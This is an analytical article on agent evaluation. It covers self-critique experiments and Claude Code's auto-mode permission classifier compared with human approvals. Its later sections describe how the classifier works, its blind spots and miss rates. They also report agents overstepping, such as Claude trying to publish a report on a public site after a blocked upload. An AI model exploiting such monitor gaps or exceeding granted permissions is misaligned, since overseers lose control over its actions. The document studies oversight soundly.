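The finished program could arrange, mix and play music, and Rajasekaran made a short piece with it by giving instructions to its built-in agent. But Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that the music was poor. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could check that a drum track existed but not whether it sounded good. Tuning the evaluator's instructions would not fix that. A company in a similar position needs either a person who can judge the result or a tool that gives the evaluator the missing information.

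### When a separate evaluator is worth its cost

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were near that limit, and the evaluator caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work alone, so the evaluator was unnecessary for those parts but still helped with the hardest ones. The rule is sensible, but it rests on one engineer's review of the results, without published success rates for either model. It is also hard to apply, because a company has to know how reliable the model is on a task before it can decide whether to use an evaluator.

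The costs of the music run suggest a more generous rule for evaluating long builds. The three evaluations together cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, one evaluation costs about as much as three or four minutes of a person's time. Even if most evaluations find nothing, the few that find a fault, such as a record button that doesn't record, could easily pay for the rest.

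The second and third builds were the larger expense, at $42.77. That money paid for features the specification had asked for. It would have been wasted if the evaluator had demanded changes that nobody needed. The table also leaves out the hours someone spent tuning the evaluator. That time is easier to justify for a company that will build many similar applications than for a company building just one, and some of the tuning may need repeating when the model changes.

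### Tests by other people

The best evidence from outside Anthropic comes from *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Tsinghua University. The team started with a basic system using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and added one component at a time, including a separate agent that verifies the work. Their benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and OSWorld, in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs.

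On the software problems, the verifier raised the success rate from 73.0% to 73.2%, or one more problem solved, while roughly doubling the number of agent calls. On the desktop tasks, success rose from 44.4% to 52.8% with about a third more calls. All the desktop percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/36, so the sample was probably 36 tasks and the gain three tasks, which could be luck. Having the agent save its progress in files worked better on both, with success rates of 75.6% on the software problems and 58.3% on the desktop tasks, and added almost no calls.

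Pan and colleagues suggest that added components help when they bring the work closer to what the final test accepts, and help less when they apply a different standard. This may explain the tiny gain on the software problems, where a verifier can approve a repair that the benchmark's tests then reject. But these tasks took minutes, and a verifier may help more in a build that lasts hours, where faults can go unnoticed in many more places.

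A developer known as ridermw tried to reproduce Anthropic's result using the older Claude Sonnet 4 and five programming tasks, three small and two medium-sized. A single agent passed three tasks and the three-agent system passed four, taking 1.8 times as long overall. The additional task was a medium-sized one, a notification feature for a web application, and the single agent's version of it did not work.

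ridermw reads this as strong support for the three-agent design, but it says little about the evaluator. The system passed that task on its first attempt, before the evaluator had sent anything back. The planner may have helped, or the single agent may have been unlucky. In two other tasks the generator did turn a failing grade into a pass after feedback, but the single agent had passed both without any. A fifth task, a timing fault in a Go program, defeated both systems. So the evaluator's feedback never rescued a task that the single agent had failed. With one counted run per task and system, and the same model giving the grades, this is only a hint.

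The replication supports Anthropic's warning about lenient evaluators. In one task, half of the 22 visible tests failed, but the evaluator still gave functionality 8 out of 10. A program could have rejected any work that failed its tests, regardless of the evaluator's grade.

Anthropic has since turned the idea into a product feature. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes how customers write down what a good result looks like and a separate grader sends the work back until it meets that standard. The company reports that this raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That fits Rajasekaran's rule. But the 10 points are the best case, and Anthropic published neither the number of tasks nor the added cost. Some of the gain may also come from the written standard rather than the separate grader, as it did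 with the web pages.

The product can also be used for work other than software. Anthropic's *Outcomes* gives the example of a research brief that looks finished but covers one topic thinly, misquotes a source or cites a press release instead of the original filing. It notes that people could have written down most of their corrections before the agent started. Doing so is useful even without a grader, and it gives people back some of the control over requirements that the planner had taken from them.

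Anthropic's staff are cautious about using the full system in production. Wilson thinks it mainly suits new projects unless a team customises and tests it for an existing one, and Prabaker did not name any internal production tool that the system had built from start to finish. For existing products, Wilson described a narrower process in which one agent watches for problems and reports them, another writes a fix, and the pull request goes through automated checks and human review before it is merged.

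## Does self-critique improve results? The controlled experiments

Anthropic's engineers had a separate agent do the grading because an agent that graded its own work approved it too readily. Having the first agent review its own work would be cheaper. Researchers have tested this kind of self-review on short problems with known answers, where they can count how often it corrects a mistake and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

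### Repairs minus damage

Self-critique can only help when an answer is wrong, and it can only do harm when an answer is right. Its net gain is therefore the share of answers that it turns from wrong to right, minus the share that it turns from right to wrong:

net gain = (1 − a) × d × r − a × f × s

Here *a* is the accuracy before the critique. The critic detects a share *d* of the wrong answers, and the model corrects a share *r* of those. The critic also flags a share *f* of the right answers as wrong, and the model changes a share *s* of those to wrong answers.

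In a hypothetical example, a model gets 60% of its answers right. Its critic flags 24% of the wrong answers and the model corrects half of those flagged, which adds 4.8 percentage points (40% × 24% × 50%). The critic also flags 20% of the right answers and the model makes half of those wrong, which removes 6 points (60% × 20% × 50%). Accuracy falls from 60% to 58.8%, even though the critic flags a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

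The effect of critique depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. With the same four rates, critique breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 55%. A model that starts at 30% gains 5.4 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 7.8.

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this account. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The models answered, then went through one round of Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/98, so there were probably 98 puzzles, and the counts below assume that number.

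| Model | Right before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 11 of 60 | 24 of 38 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 27 of 81 | 11 of 17 | 33 |
| o3-mini | 85 | 11 of 13 | 11 of 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 5 of 15 | 37 of 83 | 51 |

With self-critique, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each corrected a third of their wrong answers. GPT-4o changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers to begin with that it still gained 16 puzzles overall, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 32. Self-critique that helps a company's weak model may therefore no longer help after an upgrade.

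The effect was larger on these puzzles than on the other tasks. Averaged over five tasks, which also included sorting words, finding checkmates and competition mathematics, the same round of Self-Refine lowered accuracy from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, but raised it from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o.

Wan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, in which the model writes a structured description of the problem and then solves it again, so they had little reason to get the best results from Self-Refine. Some of the drop in scores may also be due to formatting rather than poor judgement. Under another critique method in the same comparison, o3-mini went from 85 correct puzzles to none, which suggests that the scoring program could not read the format of its answers.

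### The argument since 2023

Two methods from 2023 made self-critique popular: Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, and Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues. Self-Refine needs nothing except the model. In Reflexion, an agent attempts a whole task, receives a result such as a failed test or a game score, writes down what went wrong and starts again. Only Reflexion gives the model new information, so if it works, this is evidence for outside feedback at least as much as for self-critique.

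Objections came the same year. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) summarise two in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 became less accurate on school mathematics and common-sense questions when they tried to correct themselves without outside help, although the stronger model tended to lose less accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues found a modest improvement on planning problems, but the model approved many plans that did not work.

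### ReFlect: critique that found almost nothing

In May 2026, *ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) reported more discouraging results. Its sole author is Fan Huang of Indiana University Bloomington, not the Jie Huang of the 2023 paper.

The pilot study had 360 runs. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, attempted ten problems of each of six kinds: software repair, questions about scientific papers, logic, competition mathematics, household planning and questions about financial tables. Each model attempted every problem three times, once answering directly, once alternating between reasoning and actions (a method called ReAct), and once using ReAct but pausing every three steps to go through a five-point checklist about its own work.

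Huang writes that the checklist never beat either of the other methods on any kind of task. In the detailed scores, which cover four of the six kinds, it never beat direct answering, but it did slightly better than ReAct on two measures of household planning, one for each model. Each group had ten problems, so one problem moves a score by ten points, and small differences between the methods mean little.

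In an audit of the reflections, 90 of 100 from Qwen raised no issue and mostly repeated that there were no contradictions and the work was on track. The checklist changed the final answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's.

In the formula, *d* was close to zero, so there was almost nothing to repair. The checklist still did harm because it led to so much text. Llama repeated the same phrase over and over in 14 of its 60 runs, and a quarter of its runs hit the output limit before finishing.

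This was a weak form of self-critique, since the model had to solve the problem and check its solution in one response. Huang therefore also tested Self-Refine, which puts the critique in a separate call, and Reflexion, using the same two models and 300 problems. The table gives the results from a single run and from a later comparison that averaged three runs and corrected the scoring of the financial questions. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and their number largely determines the cost.

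| Method | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, three runs and corrected scoring | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.0% | 26.9% | 2,001 |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 13.4% | 27.2% | 8,361 |
| Reflexion, three attempts | 19.2% | 27.8% | 32,062 |

In the later comparison, which is more reliable than the single run, answering directly, Self-Refine and Reflexion scored within a point of each other. The safest conclusion is that critique barely changed these models' accuracy, while Self-Refine used four times as many tokens and Reflexion 16 times as many. In the single run, Self-Refine did slightly worse than answering directly and Reflexion did clearly better, which would fit the idea that only outside feedback helps.

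Huang also reports that nine kinds of checker accepted wrong answers in 76% to 98% of cases. These figures can't be read as precise failure rates, because the definition doesn't make clear what the percentage is a share of, and it counts any answer with less than full marks as wrong. Even a checker with access to the correct answer scored 87%, which would make no sense if the figure were simply the share of wrong answers accepted. The checkers were evidently lenient, but the 76% figure is too unclear to use in the formula.

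Models also rarely repaired their mistakes. In every configuration where the checker objected at least 50 times, only 11% to 16% of the problems it objected to ended with a correct answer. Telling a model that something is wrong, and even what is wrong, is often not enough for it to find the right answer.

Having the model write a program and running it did help. One competition problem was to count the different numerators that appear when every repeating decimal with a four-digit block is written as a fraction in lowest terms, then give the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. Qwen answered 0 when prompted directly, with ReAct and with Self-Refine, because each time it used the same shortcut, which leaves out some of the numerators. Reflexion produced no readable answer after three attempts. When the harness had Qwen write three short programs that counted the numerators one by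 one, two printed the correct answer, 392, and a majority vote discarded the third result.

Replacing free-text reasoning with programs for the mathematics and financial questions raised accuracy to 28.0% in the single run and to 29.3% in the later comparison, where direct answers scored 26.9%. A fuller version with specialised tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 27% to 56% across five kinds of task. Much of that gain came from a program that tracked the objects in the household tasks. But the study tested critique only on the two models from 2024, so it does not show how well Sonnet 4.5 would criticise its own answers.

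### Planning problems, where it worked

The strongest result in favour of self-critique comes from Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a hand has to move blocks from one arrangement to another. The hand must be empty to pick up a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it. A formal description of the problem states all such rules.

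Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan and then checked it in a separate call. For each action in turn, it looked up the conditions, decided whether the current arrangement met them, and wrote down the resulting arrangement. If it found a fault, it wrote a new plan with the failed plans and their critiques as context. The loop ended when the model approved a plan or after ten rounds of critique. A conventional program scored the final plans, but the model did not see the results.

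On 600 planning problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised the success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%. The rate reached 89.3% when the model criticised each plan five times and followed the majority verdict. When the scoring program did all the checking instead, the rate was 91.5%, so the model's own verdicts provided most of the benefit of a perfect checker.

| Problem set | One attempt | Self-critique | Perfect checker |
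|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Deliveries, harder version | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Robot, rooms and keys | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Robot, rooms and keys, harder version | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Other models also improved on the problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4o went from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

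The result depended on how the model checked the plans. Bohnet and colleagues tested weaker instructions on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. With the rules and the three-step procedure, success rose by about 24 points, to 79.5%. It was 74.4% without the rules and 64.0% without either the rules or the procedure. When the prompt only asked the model to reason about whether the plan was correct, success rose by 1.4 points.

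This probably explains much of the difference from ReFlect. Finding a plan requires searching many possible sequences of moves, while checking one requires answering a series of small questions, such as whether a block has anything on top of it. False alarms were also very rare (*f* was close to zero), so critique spoiled almost no correct plans. The remaining errors were mostly bad plans that the model approved.

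The full procedure used about six model calls per problem, or 14 with five votes. Some of the gain comes from making several attempts, since the comparison is with a single plan. But extra attempts only help if the model recognises which plans need replacing. With the vaguest prompt, it approved most plans early and stopped after about three calls.

When rules are as explicit as Blocksworld's, a programmer can write an exact checker, and the researchers used one for their scoring. So self-critique is more useful when the rules are written down but nobody has turned them into a program. A company's travel policy might be an example, although real policies contain exceptions and vague terms that Blocksworld does not.

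### Another look or another attempt

A model that has time left can criticise its first answer, or it can solve the problem several more times from the beginning and choose an answer by vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, August 2026) combines the two. Four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem. Each solution then went through four rounds in which the model continued the reasoning, criticised it and corrected it. A vote among the eight final answers decided the result.

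This method beat the best of five simpler methods in 13 of 20 combinations of model and test, tied in two and lost in five. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the largest gain, on a set of 500 problems where a vote between eight ordinary solutions scored 29.4% and the refined solutions scored 58.0%.

Critique accounts for little of that gain. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and kept the repeated rewriting, the same model scored 55.6%, so rewriting contributed 26.2 of the 28.6 points and critique 2.4. Across the two models and five tests, the critique step added between 0 and 6.7 points, and the largest gain was equivalent to about two problems on a short competition. Some of the improvement from rewriting may come from tidier answers, since the scoring program compares the text of each final answer with the correct one.

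The comparison with voting is also uneven, because generating eight solutions and putting each through four rounds of three steps takes 104 model calls, while the ordinary vote takes eight. The researchers acknowledge that they matched the number of solutions, not the total computing. They argue that 104 ordinary solutions might not do as well, because new attempts increasingly repeat old ones. On one competition, the number of distinct lines of reasoning rose only from about 1.2 in two attempts to 2.5 in 32. The argument is fair, but a vote among 104 solutions would have tested this directly.

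The comparison that matters to a company is between self-critique and a fresh attempt. If five critiques cost as much as five fresh solutions, the company should try both on its own tasks before choosing.

### Critique during longer tasks

An agent that works through many steps needs to catch its mistakes along the way, because by the end it may have acted on them. But critiquing every step takes a lot of compute, and each critique could lead the agent to abandon a correct action. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) tried calling the critic only when the agent was unsure.

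Their main example is ALFWorld, a simulated household in text form where an agent has to find and move objects. At each step the harness has a list of valid actions, and the model assigns a probability to each. The harness then computes a score:

score = normalised entropy + 1 if the top two actions are nearly tied

Normalised entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, from 0 if one action has all of it to 1 if every action is equally likely. The extra point covers cases where the model has narrowed a long list down to two actions but gives them similar probabilities. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness calls a critic, which is the same model with different instructions, and the agent takes the action the critic suggests.

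The reasoning behind the threshold resembles the first half of the net-gain formula. A critique is worthwhile when the chance that the next action is wrong exceeds *c* / (ρ × γ), where *c* is the cost of asking, ρ is the chance that the critic corrects an error, and γ is the value of a correction. If the critic corrects half of all errors and a correction is worth ten times the cost of asking, a critique is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20%.

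This calculation leaves out the second half of the formula, the right actions that the critic changes to wrong ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the critic can be wrong, but the approximation has no term for it. The score also misses errors the model is confident about. An agent that is certain it should delete the wrong file produces a low score, so it gets no critique.

Success on ALFWorld nevertheless rose from 24.6% to 78.3%, with about as many tokens as plain ReAct. The gain cannot all be attributed to critique, because the method also retrained the agent on its own successful runs, once for every ten successes. The agent needed the critic less as it improved. Using critique where the agent is uncertain seems sound, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a list of possible actions. No such list exists for a coding agent, which can write any command.

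In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic before using it. Their agents handled simulated customer requests over roughly 30 to 50 turns, and the critic checked each action for invented facts, broken rules and wrong tools before the agent carried it out. The critic is a separate evaluator, so this is not self-critique in the strict sense, but the results show what a critic can do in a longer task. It learned only from retail examples but also worked in three other fields.

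| Field | Tasks | 8B agent alone | 8B agent with critic | 4B agent alone | 4B agent with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 30.0% | 29.8% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| Airline | 50 | 9.5% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 27.5% |
| Telecom | 18 | 30.6% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| Telehealth | 20 | 37.5% | 32.5% | 33.8% | 28.8% |

The critic helped both agents with airline and telecom requests and made both worse in telehealth. With 18 or 20 tasks in each field, some of this is surely luck, but it is a reason to test a critic in every department where it will be used.

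A high success rate in single runs also doesn't make an agent reliable. Saeidi and colleagues measured how often an agent completed the same task in all four attempts. For the smaller agent, the critic did not raise this figure in any field, and in retail the figure fell from 16.5% to 9.6%. The larger agent improved in airline and telecom but got worse in the other two fields. A critic that sometimes rejects good actions adds to the agent's inconsistency.

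### When to stop

Under the net-gain formula, more rounds of critique do not necessarily improve accuracy. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers that a round repairs (*d* × *r*) and *q* the share of right answers that it spoils (*f* × *s*). If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves toward *p* / (*p* + *q*), regardless of where it started.

In the invented example, *p* is 12% and *q* is 10%, so accuracy moves toward 55%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 82% after one round, 76% after two and about 57% after ten. In practice, the rates change from round to round because the easy repairs tend to come first. On the planning problems, much of the improvement came in the first round.

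Stopping as soon as the critic approves an answer protects the right answers it approves. But if the critic is lenient, the loop ends before it has repaired much, as happened with the vague prompt in Blocksworld. A fixed number of rounds can instead keep revising answers that are already right. In the experiments by Bilal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight solutions scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% on one competition after two, three, four and five rounds. These differences are only a few problems each, but they give no reason to expect a fifth round to help.

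Keeping the earlier answer is safer unless the new one does better on an external check. For code, the harness can run the tests on both versions. A bad revision then wastes some tokens but does not make the result worse, as long as the tests detect the problem.

### Errors that author and reviewer share

A second reviewer is most valuable when it makes different mistakes from the author. In another invented example, an agent gets 20% of its tasks wrong. If a reviewer misses 30% of errors, whatever their cause, 6% of tasks end in an undetected error. If the reviewer shares the author's misconceptions and misses 80% of its errors, the figure is 16%. A reviewer's average performance is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will check a copy of itself.

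Models sometimes repeat their mistakes. Huang gave each model the same problems three times. Among the problems a model got wrong when answering directly, it gave the same wrong answer all three times in about 21%. For those problems, the agreement would have looked like strong confirmation. The rate was higher, 25% to 31%, when the model relied on running code, because a program based on a misreading of the problem prints the same wrong number every time.

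Other mistakes are closer to random slips, and voting across several critiques removes some of them. In the Blocksworld tests, using five critiques instead of one raised success from 79.7% to 84.6%, even though the same model wrote all five.

In the one direct test of using a different model as the reviewer, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers of Llama and Qwen. Average accuracy was 17.6%, compared with 20.5% for the best method in which the models checked themselves. Huang concludes that shared errors cannot explain why critique fails. That goes too far, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model and may have been too weak to catch the errors. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same public text. The test does show that switching to another company's model as the reviewer is not enough to make critique work.

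Giving a reviewer different information probably helps more than using a different model. The reviewers in the Bun port used the same model as the authors, but they could compare each file with the original. Anthropic's evaluator could click the buttons. GPT-4o-mini saw only a problem and an answer, so it had to solve the problem again to check the answer.

### From minutes to days

None of these experiments lasted for days. The longest tasks had around 50 turns, and most of the others were single questions. The tests of critique used models from 2024 and 2025, not the frontier models that companies now run overnight, and none had teams of agents reviewing each other's work for hours. Newer models may well be better critics, but they are also more accurate to begin with, so they have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones. It is hard to predict which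 effect is larger.

Compaction could make self-critique worse in long runs because the critic may no longer have the original instructions. In Blocksworld, removing the written rules from the prompt made the critique less effective. A harness should therefore probably give the critic the full requirements at each check, not a summary.

A company can test whether self-critique helps with its own work. It can run the critique on 200 finished tasks with known results, then count how many wrong answers the critique corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. If it corrects ten and makes six wrong, the net gain of four could easily be chance, and the company would need to test more tasks before paying for critique on every run.

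## Human approval against an automatic check: a test with 1,053 people

Critique and grading help to judge an agent's work, but someone or something must also decide whether the agent may take a particular action, such as deleting a folder or publishing a report. In Claude Code, a person originally decided by answering approval prompts. Anthropic now leaves most of these decisions to a second model, a permission classifier, in what it calls auto mode. In August 2026, it supported the change with an experiment in which people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. People stopped 13.6% of them and the classifier stopped 89%.

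### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

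The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue predicts this decline but explains only a small part of the failure. People missed about 83% of the commands even when they were fresh, so showing them fewer prompts might only bring them back to a poor starting level. The decline itself is also uncertain, because each tester saw only one planted command. The experiment compared different people at different points and did not track how each person's attention changed. Many of those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the beginning.

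### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

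If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943 (89.6%) and miss 110. That is six more than the classifier would stop alone, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. To achieve it, people would have to answer every prompt in more than a thousand sessions.

People blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes, people would have blocked 13.6% of these commands, or about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people as well. The same problem weakens a second reviewer who shares the author's blind spots. Anthropic did not publish the commands, so outsiders can't tell what the 110 that both missed had in common.

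The benefit also depends on how a company combines human approval with the automatic check. If a person had to confirm each block, and stopped commands as rarely as these testers did, only 137 commands would stay blocked and the person would let the other 800 through. In practice people would probably do better, because a block notice from the classifier is a stronger warning than an ordinary prompt and appears less often, but the experiment did not test this.

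Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the people or the automatic check blocked during the experiment. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been useless.

### Why people approve so much

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its March engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. The planted command is a better test of carelessness, because approving it was always wrong.

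People treat plans differently from permission prompts. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another design, so this is not a rate of errors caught. But it suggests that people read plans, which arrive less often than permission prompts and concern choices users have opinions about. A company with limited human attention would probably benefit more from focusing it on plans.

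Many users had stopped relying on permission prompts before auto mode became the default. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. These rules were often broad enough to allow any program in a language such as Python. For these users, the classifier replaced very little human review.

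Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people's supervision changes with experience. It measured the length of turns, which run from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Multi-day runs were therefore extreme cases at the time. The figures cover only interactive sessions and predate auto mode, so long runs may be more common now.

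Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

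The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions can steer a drifting run, but they offer little protection against a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone reads it.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The newsletter Latent Space points out that nobody else has such usage data, so outsiders cannot check the numbers. Anthropic also gains commercially when its agents work with fewer interruptions. The August experiment still supports Anthropic's argument, though it provides much less evidence about asking people to approve a few important actions.

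### How the classifier decides

The harness usually lets the agent read and search files without a check. It does the same for edits inside the project folder, since developers can see and reverse them with version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The engineers left out the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification could not sway the decision, and the results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. However, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier cannot tell whether the job belongs to the user because it never receives the list.

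The check has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same information and can overturn the decision. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 harmless actions, while both stages blocked about 40. But the second stage let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine of the 52.

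In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

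Anthropic's current documentation lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default, such as deploying to a live system, mass-deleting data in cloud storage and merging a pull request that no person has approved. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and its target. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch.

Users can also add restrictions during a conversation, such as "don't push", but relying on these during a long run is risky because the classifier looks for them in the transcript at every check, and compaction can remove the message that contained them. A restriction that must last for days belongs in the settings as a deny rule, which the harness enforces regardless of what the transcript contains.

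### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. Harmless actions alone should seldom trigger a pause. At the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' work, auto mode would block about four in 1,000 harmless actions.

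In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer a prompt. The March version of Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight run, but people also lose a chance to notice that an agent keeps attempting something forbidden. Companies that leave agents running overnight should probably add their own alert for repeated blocks.

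### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in.

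Auto mode became the default for Enterprise in the autumn. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, recorded it as the starting mode on three plans on 26 August and on every plan by 12 November. Administrators can turn it off, and some companies make their own exceptions. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval. Unattended runs also start with manual approval if nobody has chosen a mode, and the harness then blocks any action that would need an approval prompt.

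In an update of 22 October, Anthropic extended the default beyond Claude Code, announcing that most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode from the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. The evidence for this step is thinner because the published data cover only Claude Code. An app that sends messages or edits business records may have nothing like version control to reverse a mistake.

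### How far the experiment reaches

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the results in the announcement of that product's new default. An outside firm recorded the testers' answers, which makes the results more credible, but Anthropic has not released the data for others to reanalyse.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than an employee would. They lost nothing if a strange command wiped a temporary test environment, and some may have assumed that the researchers had made the environment safe. People probably catch more than 13.6% when the files are their own. But to match the classifier they would have to catch more than six times as many, which seems unlikely given their habits in ordinary use. The finding that the classifier catches more than people do is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap, at least for plainly dangerous commands.

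Planted commands are also unusual because they do not arise from the agent's work. Real mistakes more often look like a sensible next step, as when an agent finishes a task with a password it has found, which makes them harder for both people and the classifier to notice. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of the 52 real mistakes, but with so few real cases the difference may be due to chance.

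With one command per session, the experiment also could not show how a whole deployment would turn out. It did not measure whether the agent found another way to do the same damage or how much useful work the blocks delayed. It could not show whether people who rarely review commands gradually lose the skill.

Anthropic tried to fill some of this gap with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

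This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. They may have preferred manual approval for work on live systems, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes, and that work has more potential to cause serious harm. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate would look lower without the mode being any safer.

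Outside firms hired by Anthropic also tested the system against deliberate attacks with encouraging results, though Willison wants more independent confirmation.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), produced a very different number. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The tasks were routine maintenance in simulated company systems: cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and code branches.

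For each request, the researchers had written down what the agent could and could not change. In one task, it could cancel a job called job-dev-4812-a but not one called job-dev-4812-s. They varied how specifically the request named its target, how many items it covered, and whether it concerned a development system or a live one. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's permission (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

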